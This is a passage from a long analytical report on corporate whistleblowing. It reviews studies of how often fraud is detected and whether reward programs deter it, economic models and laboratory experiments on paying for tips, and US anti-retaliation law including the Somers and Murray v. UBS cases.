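They tested three other explanations for the higher rate of employee whistleblowing in health care. The first was that rewards attract baseless accusations, but the share of frivolous suits was lower in health care than elsewhere. The second was that people in regulated industries are more sensitive to wrongdoing, but employees in those industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud. The third was that health care companies have fewer layers of management, so more employees see what executives do. Companies with fewer layers did have more employee whistleblowers, but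 accounting for this hardly changed the health care effect.

The evidence is good, but it comes from few cases. The percentages imply that there were only about 17 in health care and that employees exposed roughly seven of them. If they had exposed four, the share would have been 24%. The gap is significant at the 1% level, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 27 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that the job protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002, which came without any reward, made a difference.

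### How much fraud nobody finds

All 216 frauds were detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many others were not, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After the Enron scandal, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the books closely. Journalists and short sellers were also searching Andersen's clients for similar frauds.

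The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra attention could not have deterred them. They then assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Under those assumptions:

detection rate = share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of Andersen clients with an exposed fraud

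Suppose fraud is found at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, a further 2% of the other companies had undetected fraud, and the normal detection rate is one in three.

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" by Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimates that 33% of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%. The estimate ranges from 29% for frauds that auditors expose to 52% for accounting violations that lead to SEC enforcement. The paper concludes that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

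The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is surely false, since about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. But this error means the true detection rate is below 33%, which strengthens the conclusion that most fraud stays hidden. The assumption about honesty matters more, because if Andersen's clients were less honest than other companies, the method overestimates the amount of undetected fraud. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998–2000 and found no sign of this. They also checked companies in Texas, where Enron had its headquarters.

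Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 cases, or 12%. If between a third and a half of frauds come to light, employees exposed only about 4–6% of all large corporate frauds. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from the two papers, which define fraud differently. The data also end before the SEC started paying awards for accounting tips.

More recent figures cover a different problem, people defrauding their own employers, and suggest that employees play a much larger role in detecting it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about the largest case they have recently investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). ACFE found that employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employees' tips exposed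 about 24% of the cases.

Employers generally want to know if a clerk is stealing from them. A misleading submission usually benefits the company, at least for a while, so the person who reports it will probably be less welcome. The survey also covers only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, so it can't show what share of thefts is discovered.

### Penalties in cases with whistleblowers

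An insider can also help after an investigation has begun. An SEC lawyer who suspects that a company invented sales may need someone to identify which of 4,000 invoices are false and who asked for them.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compares cases with and without help from whistleblowers. The researchers took all SEC and Justice Department actions for financial misrepresentation since 2002 and looked for employee allegations about the same companies. Many of these allegations came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency. OSHA also handles retaliation complaints from corporate whistleblowers and must pass their allegations to the SEC. The researchers obtained 934 of them through a freedom of information request.

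Penalties against companies were $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one, according to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017). Penalties against employees were $69.4 million with a whistleblower and $22.8 million without one, and prison sentences were 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without one. Regulators also began proceedings sooner when there was a whistleblower.

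The researchers urge caution about the penalty amounts because a few very large ones distort them. An earlier draft, summarized by JD Supra, put the extra penalty for companies at $77 million, compared with $22 million in the published version. The extra prison time barely changed, from 22 months in the draft to 19 in the final paper, so it is probably the more reliable result. The draft also found that enforcement actions lasted about ten months longer with a whistleblower. This is consistent with the finding that they began sooner, since a case can start early and still take longer.

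In 135 of the 148 whistleblowing cases, the employee complained to OSHA after regulators had already started to investigate. The paper is therefore mostly about confirming fraud rather than discovering it. The researchers also couldn't observe whether the SEC or prosecutors used what the employee told OSHA.

Selection is the harder problem, because cases with a whistleblower may have differed from the others from the start. Large frauds involve more employees, so somebody is more likely to complain, and they also lead to larger penalties. Suppose there are 100 large frauds, each with a $50 million penalty, and 100 small ones, each with a $5 million penalty. Whistleblowers come forward in 40 of the large cases and 10 of the small ones, but regulators ignore them all, so they have no effect on the penalties. The average penalty is still $41 million in cases with a whistleblower and $23 million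 in cases without one.

The researchers reduced this problem by controlling for factors such as the number and type of violations. But an investigator might know that a fraud is unusually blatant even if none of the variables capture this. A strong case could also prompt employees to blow the whistle, for instance because managers frightened by the investigation start firing people.

The sample also omits tips that led nowhere, like Harry Markopolos's early submissions about Madoff, because it includes only cases that regulators brought.

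### Finding a comparison group for a law that covers everyone

Whistleblower programs may deter fraud as well as expose it, because people may refrain from wrongdoing if they expect someone to report it. Deterrence could be a program's most valuable effect, but it is hard to measure because fraud that never happens produces no tip, case or award.

The SEC's award program took effect in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform law, and covered practically every listed US company at once. If accounting improved afterwards, the program might be responsible, but so might the recovery from the financial crisis or another part of the same law. Researchers had hardly any similar companies outside the program to use for comparison.

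Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, looked instead for companies for which the program changed less. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had general False Claims Acts of their own that rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state. If a company falsifies its accounts while a state pension fund owns its shares, it has arguably defrauded the state, and an employee can claim a reward. A company in Texas could therefore come under California's law because a California pension fund held its stock.

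Berger and Lee used companies that such funds owned between 2008 and 2010 as the control group, because those companies already faced the threat of a paid whistleblower. The other companies first faced it in 2011. The sample covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches.

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in a group newly affected by a law with the change over the same period in a group the law affects less or not at all. If the average risk score falls from 1.00 to 0.70 at newly affected companies and from 1.00 to 0.85 at the others, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.15 points (0.30 minus 0.15).

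Berger and Lee measured fraud risk with the F-score, a formula that other accounting researchers had built from the financial statements of companies the SEC had caught misstating their accounts. The score rises with unusual accruals (revenues and costs recorded before any cash changes hands) and with certain patterns in a company's performance and fundraising. A company with a score of 1 is about as likely as the average company to have misstated its accounts.

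One study found that the SEC's whistleblower program reduced the likelihood of fraud at newly exposed companies by 12–22% relative to the control group, depending on the statistical model. This may understate the effect because the program also covered the control companies. If their managers became more careful too, the comparison subtracts that improvement.

State laws provide a second test, because states passed them in different years. Berger and Lee found that the likelihood of fraud fell by 11.5% after a company came under a general state law, and by more where the rewards were larger. An earlier version of the work, Lee's *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?* (2017), put the reduction at 7%, using 24 pension funds in 16 states. As a check, Lee looked at states that reward only people who expose Medicaid fraud, where ownership by the state's pension funds should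 not make managers more careful about accounting. Lee found no effect in those states, which makes it less likely that the reduction arose only because pension funds picked companies whose accounts were improving.

Berger and Lee's explanation requires managers to know, or at least suspect, that a state pension fund's shareholding exposes them to a reward law in another state. Lee found that the effect was no stronger when the fund owned more of the company, which is surprising because managers notice large shareholders. Lee concludes that exposure alone matters. But many managers may never have heard of the state laws, in which case the study lacked a true control group.

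If companies tighten their internal controls, auditors take on less risk and might charge lower fees. *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that Lee's draft found audit fees fell after both the state laws and the federal program. The published paper found no effect of the federal program on fees. This removes one piece of evidence for deterrence but doesn't refute it, since auditors may also charge more for a client that could attract a whistleblower.

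### Does a lower risk score mean less fraud?

The F-score is a weak point of the paper. Lee reports that it correctly identifies about 70% of companies that misstated their accounts, but it also flags many others. In the data that Dyck and colleagues used for 1998–2000, about 41% of large companies that Andersen did not audit scored above 1.4, a level that is supposed to indicate a strong likelihood of manipulation. If around 10% of large companies were committing fraud, at least three-quarters of the flagged ones were innocent.

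A fall in the average score could therefore come from changes at honest companies, such as slower growth or fewer risky projects. Lee raises the possibility that worried managers took fewer business risks, and tests for it. The statistical models also remove any error that stays constant for a given company, but not an error that changes in 2011 by more for one group than for the other.

Berger and Lee combine the midpoint of their range, 17%, with an estimate that about 11% of large listed companies commit fraud. They calculate that the program keeps about 1.9% of large listed companies from committing fraud. It is believable that the program deters some fraud, but their calculation assumes that a 17% drop in a risk score means 17% fewer frauds, which nobody has shown. They also don't estimate what whistleblower programs cost.

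Counting detected frauds can mislead, because a good program reduces fraud and also raises the chance of detecting it. Suppose a program cuts fraud from 100 cases to 80 and raises the detection rate from 30% to 40%. The number of detected frauds rises from 30 to 32, so the program looks like a failure.

Such counts are hard to interpret. In *Whistleblower laws and corporate fraud*, Cordis and Lambert (2017) studied the 18 states whose laws protected private employees from retaliation, and found fewer convictions for corporate fraud where people were more aware of those laws. They interpreted this as deterrence. That is reasonable if awareness led to more tips and prosecutors acted on them, because convictions would then have risen unless fraud fell. But prosecutors in some states may instead have brought fewer cases.

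### Other comparisons point the same way

Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, found that fraudulent financial reporting became less likely after 2011, even when they controlled for economic trends and other changes in the Dodd-Frank Act. The decline was largest at companies with weak internal reporting systems, which makes sense because their employees have more reason to go straight to the SEC. Wiedman and Zhu attribute the decline to better internal whistleblower programs and more capable members on the audit committees that oversee company accounts.

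According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, the researchers found in their 2017 draft that abnormal accruals, those that a company's cash flows, sales and equipment don't explain, were about 11% lower in the years after the program began than in the years before. The data covered 2006 to 2014. They found no significant fall at health care companies, where employees could already earn qui tam rewards, and a larger fall at US companies than at Canadian ones.

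Each comparison group has a different weakness. Health care changed greatly after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, so health care companies' accounts might have changed differently anyway. There are also fewer of these companies, which makes a real decline harder to detect. Canadian companies were not subject to Dodd-Frank's other rules, such as the shareholder votes on executive pay that began in the United States in 2011. The best reason to take the comparisons seriously together is that a skeptic would need a different explanation for each.

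The two studies are not fully independent, however, because Berger and Lee use the same starting date as Wiedman and Zhu and a similar kind of accounting score. If something else in 2011 made accruals look cleaner at companies with poor controls, it could have skewed both results.

In *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jacob Raleigh of Monash University looks for deterrence in insider trading profits rather than accounting scores. He examined 19,999 purchases that top executives made of their own companies' shares between 2007 and 2014. Executives who buy on secret good news tend to make unusually large profits. After the whistleblower program began, executives' profits at companies that had lobbied against it fell by 0.05–0.10 percentage points a day relative to those at other companies.

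Raleigh found similar results when he looked at companies with weak internal reporting systems, or companies whose share prices had risen when Congress passed the law. The first check adds less evidence than it seems to, because other researchers had found that the companies that lobbied also tended to have weaker systems. The result is still somewhat surprising, because an executive can trade on inside information without help and leave few records, so whistleblowers might seem to pose little threat. However, smaller profits are only indirect evidence of less illegal trading, and the companies that lobbied may have changed in other ways after 2010.

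### What happens after an actual complaint

Managers may also change their behavior after an actual complaint. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that companies reduced their misreporting and aggressive tax practices after employees made allegations, compared with control companies. The reduction lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

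POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* describes a sample of 317 listed companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA between 2003 and 2010. The sample leaves out employees who reported something and suffered no retaliation, or who suffered retaliation but never filed a complaint, so it probably underrepresents companies that handle reports well.

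Wilde's results may also have an explanation other than the whistleblowing. Suppose managers distort the accounts unusually heavily in one bad year, and an accountant objects and loses her job. The accounts would probably look more normal two years later even if she had said nothing, because extreme years tend to be followed by ordinary ones. Comparison with the control companies solves this problem only if their accounts had been equally extreme. An SEC investigation might also have started at about the same time, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the complaint.

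Nearly all of these complaints came before the SEC's award program existed. If the effect is real, complaints can restrain managers even when the whistleblower isn't paid.

### Companies that moved their accountants abroad

The most important contrary evidence comes from *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025), which studied foreign companies with US operations from 2005 to 2015. The whistleblower program covered only the companies registered with the SEC. After it began, those companies cut their US accounting staff by 7.0% more than the unregistered companies did.

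The companies hired fewer accountants in the United States and more elsewhere. They did not cut other US staff significantly, and their US sales held up, so they were apparently not leaving the country. They also tried to keep their existing senior accountants, who know so much that upsetting them would be risky. The cuts to US accounting staff were larger at companies more exposed to corruption and at those from countries whose regulators cooperate less with the SEC.

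Avoiding whistleblowers fits the pattern better than saving money as a reason to move accounting abroad. An accountant in a country that shares little information with the SEC is harder for US investigators to reach and may be less likely to contact them. Lower wages might also motivate a move, but they would not obviously explain why cooperation between regulators matters.

Lin and colleagues also found that the quality of these companies' financial reports fell after the program began, judging partly by the F-score. They call this evidence suggestive and see it as compatible with the improvement at US companies, which can't easily move their accountants overseas. That seems right, but if the F-score is evidence that the program works at US companies, it is also evidence that the program backfired at these companies.

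Managers can respond to a whistleblower program by behaving better or by ensuring that fewer potential whistleblowers know about misconduct. Even without a foreign office, a company could restrict access to a database or divide a task so that no employee sees all of it. Studies of risk scores would detect these changes only if they also affected the company's accounts.

### No such estimates for nuclear plants or drug trials

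A search found no published study that estimates the causal effect of the NRC's allegation program or the FDA's complaint channels on how many misleading submissions companies file or how many of these the agencies detect. It found only research on related questions. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examines how the number of tips to OSHA changes after the agency publicizes its enforcement actions. It notes that employees often don't know a regulator's whistleblower program exists. Like the NRC and the FDA, OSHA regulates safety, but the number of tips it receives doesn't measure how many hazards companies hide.

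The health care results of Dyck and colleagues come closest to the FDA's work, but they concern frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits. They also don't distinguish employees who expose false Medicare bills from those who expose fabricated trial results.

The lack of evidence is partly due to how the programs work. The NRC accepts allegations about every plant it licenses and pays for none of them, so researchers can't compare plants with different rewards or start dates. They also have no standard measure of how honest a reactor safety analysis is. If Congress let the FDA pay for tips about medical devices a few years before tips about drugs, researchers could compare how often inspectors found false data in each industry.

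## Theory and laboratory experiments on paying for tips

Regulators rarely learn about people who decide not to send a tip. Economists have therefore modeled the decision, and some researchers have studied it in laboratory experiments, where they can observe both people who report and people who keep quiet.

### What an award has to outweigh

On a simple economic view, an employee who knows about a misleading submission reports it if

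s × W + M > r × L

Here s is the chance that the tip succeeds and earns an award, W is the size of the award, and M is the monetary value the employee places on doing the right thing. The chance of retaliation is r, and L is what retaliation would cost the employee, including a lost career.

Suppose an engineer thinks her tip has a 10% chance of earning $2 million and a 50% chance of provoking retaliation that would cost her $600,000. She values a clear conscience at $50,000. The expected benefit of reporting is $250,000 and the expected cost is $300,000, so she keeps quiet. Most of the changes in the table would each be enough to make her report.

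| Change | Value of reporting | Expected cost | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Chance of success rises to 20% | $450,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Award rises to $3 million | $350,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Moral value rises to $150,000 | $350,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Chance of retaliation falls to 30% | $250,000 | $180,000 | Yes |
| Loss from retaliation falls to $400,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
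| No award | $50,000 | $300,000 | No |

Doubling the chance of success increases a potential whistleblower's incentive to report as much as doubling the award does, and it may cost the regulator less. Without an award, as at the NRC, she would report only if the chance of retaliation fell below about 8%.

The formula probably overstates the value of awards. A whistleblower can be fired within weeks but may wait years for an award, and most people would value a 10% chance of $2 million at less than $200,000.

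### How large an award should be

The law professor Yehonatan Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, looks for the smallest award that deters wrongdoing. He concludes that it should rise with what the whistleblower personally stands to lose by reporting. A young employee at a start-up, who has more future earnings to lose, may need a larger award than a car worker close to retirement. The award should also be higher if true reports often fail.

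Givati's other main factor is the wrongdoer's gain relative to the sanction. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule. If the sanction is $50 million, a 20% chance of punishment is enough to cancel the gain. If the sanction is only $20 million, the chance has to be 50%, so the regulator must offer a larger award to persuade more reluctant people to come forward. Less serious violations usually carry lower sanctions, so they may need higher awards than serious ones.

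Paying a fixed share of the sanction does the opposite. A 20% share is $10 million in the first case and $4 million in the second. The SEC's presumption in favor of the maximum percentage in small cases slightly corrects for this. Givati objects that none of the SEC's award factors match his, which is slightly unfair because the SEC considers unusual hardship.

His earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), finds that the best award does not keep rising as whistleblowers have more to lose. The later article assumes that the regulator will use whistleblowers, while the earlier one also compares them with police officers and investigators. If people have so much to lose that only an enormous award would persuade them to report, hiring investigators may be better.

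An award should also be smaller than the sanction. Beri and Baker point out that if it were larger, a company and an employee could profit by staging a violation together. With a $10 million sanction and a $12 million award, they would have $2 million to split. The SEC's 30% cap on awards prevents this.

Large awards may also change whom companies hire. In *Whistle-Blowing and the Incentive to Hire*, De Mot and Mungan (2018) model this effect and conclude that basing awards on the worker's productivity is better than basing them on the employer's gain from the offense. Productivity-based awards would be hard to administer, but the worry about hiring is realistic, since some foreign companies cut their US accounting staff after the SEC program began.

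### False tips

If true tips can earn millions, some people will send false ones. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less for compliance than their chance of succeeding. A company gains by breaking a rule if

G > (t − f) × S

where G is its gain, S is the sanction, t is the chance of punishment if it breaks the rule and f is the chance of punishment if it obeys. With a $50 million sanction, t at 40% and f at zero, the rule deters any company that would gain less than $20 million. If false tips succeed often enough to raise f to 10%, the figure drops to $15 million, because obeying the rule no longer keeps a company safe. A thousand false tips that the regulator correctly rejects leave f at zero.

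But rejecting false tips takes time, and a regulator busy with them may miss true ones. If t falls from 40% to 30%, deterrence also falls to $15 million, even though no false tip has succeeded. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found a similar problem in a laboratory experiment. When people could get protection just by saying they believed something was wrong, they made more true reports and more false ones, and the players acting as prosecutors had less reason to investigate. Requiring facts for protection reduced the problem. Beri and Baker's reply therefore holds only if the regulator has enough staff to sort the tips.

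In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (2023), Niklas Wallmeier measured false reports directly. At the University of Hamburg, 147 students played in groups of three. A "manager" could embezzle 50 points, which made a third player lose 90. An "employee" saw whether the manager did so and could file a true or false complaint, which always led to an investigation. Afterwards the manager could either invest money with the employee or take some of the employee's money.

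In some rounds the employee had immunity, so the manager could not take money from anyone who had complained. Immunity worked much like a small award, except that a false complaint earned it too. It raised the share of employees willing to report real embezzlement from 72% to 87%, and the share willing to accuse an honest manager from 13% to 31%. Embezzlement fell from 41% to 24%. When employees had both immunity and anonymity, 89% would make a true report and 54% a false one. In that case, 8% of managers embezzled.

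With both protections, about one complaint in seven was true, compared with roughly three in four without them, mainly because there was so little embezzlement left to report. A regulator who receives mostly false tips may therefore be running a program that deters wrongdoing very well. Managers also became less willing to invest with employees, and 17% did so with both protections, compared with 34% with anonymity alone.

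The false reports are less alarming for the SEC because Wallmeier's employees got immunity whether or not they told the truth and faced no penalty for lying. The SEC pays only after a successful case, and tipsters sign under penalty of perjury. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino conclude from a formal model that awards work only when combined with penalties for fraudulent reports and reasonably accurate courts. They add that false reports have not been a major problem in several US programs.

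### Why motives matter

In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2008), Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur show that a regulator's best policy depends on why people report. They turn competing psychological theories of whistleblowing into rules of behavior and work out the best response to each. In general, the regulator should not set the highest possible penalties or pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

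This is surprising, because in most models of crime a higher penalty deters more. But an employee who wants a fault fixed and does not want her colleagues to lose their jobs may report if the company faces a moderate fine and keep quiet if the fine would bankrupt it. An employee who wants revenge would find the larger fine more attractive. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their 30 cases and a grudge in at least a third. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff, may have acted purely for money.

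If most whistleblowers act partly from conscience, paying them could backfire. In the inequality, an award raises s × W but may lower M, an effect economists call crowding out. Suppose the SEC offers the engineer $3 million, but the offer makes her feel like a paid informer, so M falls from $50,000 to minus $20,000. Reporting is then worth $280,000 to her, and she keeps quiet despite the larger award.

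Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran an experiment with 471 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants were grouped into small "firms" of one manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then "break the law", which earned money for the whole firm but took money from six people playing the public. Each employee stated in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50, and in half of the conditions it also earned a $5 reward.

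The researchers also varied whether the public knew about the harm, and whether its members could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Condition | Would report without reward | Would report with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of harm, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of harm, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of harm, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of harm, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

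Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four conditions. They did not weaken the effect of public approval, which could have happened if employees had expected the public to despise paid whistleblowers. In the third condition, the reward made no difference. Butler and colleagues suggest that visible harm gave employees a stronger moral motive, which the money then displaced. That is possible, but without a reward employees were hardly more willing to report visible harm (five of 22) than hidden harm (five of 26), so there was little sign of a stronger motive.

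Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* provides clearer evidence of crowding out. In this field experiment, employees in an education system could report colleagues who were absent from work. Offering money reduced reporting to 10% when the reports would go to the government, but raised it from 6% to 12% when the researcher guaranteed that no report would be forwarded. People apparently disliked being paid to harm a colleague. An engineer may feel differently about exposing an executive who misled a regulator, but doing so can also harm colleagues.

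A reward program may also discourage reporting by people who can't get a reward. ASIS International's *whistleblowing money v. motivation* (2018) describes a study of 166 graduate accounting students, who thought people would be more likely to report fraud if there was a reward. The researchers warn that someone who comes to see reporting as a way to earn money may not report when there is no reward. This could matter at the SEC, which pays no reward for a case with sanctions of $900,000.

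A regulator could also fine people who stay silent. In the laboratory experiment in *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016), rewards, fines for silence and even simple commands to report all increased reporting. Fines had the strongest effect, probably because people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. Outside a laboratory, however, the regulator usually doesn't know who is staying silent, and an award gives those people a reason to identify themselves that the threat of a fine does not.

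### Going to the regulator first

In Iwasaki's (2025) model, internal reporting becomes more likely as the award grows from zero, then peaks and eventually falls to zero. Companies often object that awards draw employees away from internal reporting, so that managers lose the chance to fix a problem early. The model supports this objection only for large awards.

The threat of an outside report gives a company a reason to take internal reports seriously, and a modest award makes that threat more credible. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, Iwasaki's summary of the argument, notes that many employees report internally because they expect an independent compliance department to act. If the award is too large, it outweighs that motive and they go straight to the regulator.

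Internal reporting is worth protecting only if the company responds. According to *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), laboratory participants were willing to report, and misconduct fell substantially, when punishment was severe and certain. A company that promises zero tolerance and then does nothing may make matters worse.

The SEC gives whistleblowers credit for reporting internally, which removes much of their financial reason to bypass the company. Internal reporting is optional, so they don't have to warn a manager who might destroy records.

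### Waiting for a larger award

Because an award is a share of the sanction, an employee might let a fraud grow before reporting it. *Whistle Blowing*, a formal analysis of the False Claims Act, identifies a gap between the whistleblower's private incentives and what is good for society.

Suppose an accountant expects a successful case to bring a $30 million sanction if she reports this year, or $45 million if she waits until next year. If she receives 20% of the sanction, waiting raises her award from $6 million to $9 million. But if there is a 40% chance that a colleague will report first and leave her with nothing, the expected award from waiting is only $5.4 million, so she should report now. If nobody else knows, she gains by waiting.

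The SEC's penalty for unreasonable delay is meant to keep her from waiting. If it cuts her share to 10%, next year's award is $4.5 million, and she again does better to report now. But the SEC has to find out when she learned of the fraud, and she may be the only person who knows. The penalty also weakens the incentive to report for someone who has already waited three years out of fear, although the SEC may excuse some delays.

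At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so their timing doesn't show how people behave when waiting is profitable.

### Small stakes and real careers

Laboratory researchers can see all the wrongdoing and every failure to report it, which no regulator can. They can also have people make real choices instead of describing what they would do. Schmolke and Utikal note that people's stated intention to blow the whistle is only weakly related to whether they do it. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, compare scenario studies, recollections, staged situations and economic games, and find strengths and weaknesses in each.

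The small stakes are a serious weakness of the games. Butler's employees risked $2.50 and knew they would receive the $5 reward if their manager had broken the law and the computer selected their decision. The hypothetical engineer risks $600,000 for an award she probably won't get. A mild sense of fairness can outweigh $2.50, so the games may exaggerate how many people would report without a reward. But real wrongdoing may involve a dangerous drug or reactor, which should weigh more on the conscience than a few dollars taken from fellow students.

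The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. It is reasonable to expect that rewards usually increase reporting and that unconditional protection attracts false reports. But a 40-point increase among students doesn't mean that an SEC award would persuade another 40% of accountants to come forward, because participants in these experiments didn't risk their careers by reporting.

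## Retaliation: the legal protections and what happens to people who report

People who report misconduct often put their careers at risk. Congress has tried to reduce that risk by banning retaliation, but one industry at a time. An accountant at a listed company may be able to sue under two laws, while a nurse who tells the FDA about fabricated trial data may have no federal law to rely on.

### Two laws for finance

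Congress protected corporate whistleblowers from retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, and added further protections in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors. It protects them when they report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, a violation of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. An accountant with good grounds to suspect a false entry is therefore protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

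The statutes in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* and the U.S. Code differ on whom employees must tell and how long they have to sue.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor or company investigator, a federal agency, or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
| Where a claim starts | The Labor Department; the employee can move to federal court if there is no final decision in 180 days | Federal court |
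| Deadline | 180 days after the retaliation, or after the employee learns of it | Generally six years after the retaliation or three years after learning the key facts, and never more than ten years |
| Back pay | The amount lost, with interest | Double the amount lost, with interest |

Under both laws, a court can order the employer to reinstate the employee and pay their legal costs. Employers cannot use a contract to make employees give up their Sarbanes-Oxley rights or take disputes over those rights to private arbitration.

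Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty Trust that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls, and the company fired him, allegedly in retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports like his, but he sued seven months later, after the law's deadline had passed, and relied on Dodd-Frank instead. As SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* explains, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in February 2018 that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have told the SEC, so Somers had no protection under either law.

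The federal government had supported Somers, arguing that this reading would remove much of the protection. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg conceded, according to Courthouse News, that the plain text "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals from retaliation" than the alternative. The ruling seems right as a reading of the statute, which defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. But it is awkward policy, because half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported internally first. Someone who does that at a listed company has only the weaker remedy until they also report to the SEC.

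Suppose an analyst emails her manager on Monday about false sales figures, loses her job on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Thursday. She can sue under Sarbanes-Oxley but not Dodd-Frank, because she wrote to the SEC only after she was fired. If she had written on Tuesday, she could have sought double back pay under Dodd-Frank. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) points out that employees can report to the agency before they tell their company or at the same time. Doing so is sensible, although it gives companies less time to fix a problem themselves.

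### Proving why a company fired someone

An employee also has to connect the report to the punishment. Few companies write down that they are firing someone for whistleblowing, so Sarbanes-Oxley uses a two-step test. The employee first has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the decision. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

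Trevor Murray spent 14 years in a dispute largely about this test. He wrote research reports for the bank UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and SEC rules required him to certify that the reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, told him not to alienate the traders. UBS fired Murray about a month after the second complaint.

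Murray, a UBS whistleblower, won $903,300 at a retaliation trial in 2017. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022).

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) explains that a whistleblower does not have to show that the employer felt animosity. If a manager likes an analyst but fires him for reporting the traders, the company still breaks the law. UBS had warned that innocent employers would have to pay for ordinary personnel decisions, but the Court answered that they can defend those decisions at the second step.

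In February 2025, a year after Murray's victory, the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, by two votes to one. The trial judge had let jurors treat Murray's complaints as a contributing factor if they "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. The majority held in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before firing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing has affected how the dismissal came about, but may have played no part in the decision.

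The distinction makes sense, but it's a narrow basis for overturning a verdict. Murray cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that had used the same phrase. The majority replied that none of those courts had considered whether the phrase was suitable for a jury.

The ruling also overturned the $1.77 million award for Murray's legal bills (Claims Journal, *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Tossed Despite US Supreme Court Win*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again that November (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). The trial judge ordered a retrial in February 2026, and the two sides settled the next month (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower Suit Ends In Settlement After Retrial Order*, 2026).

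Murray's case took much longer than most because it reached the Supreme Court, which few retaliation cases do. Still, his legal bills were almost twice the jury's award, and an employee with a smaller claim might struggle to find a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

### Agreements that keep people from talking to the SEC

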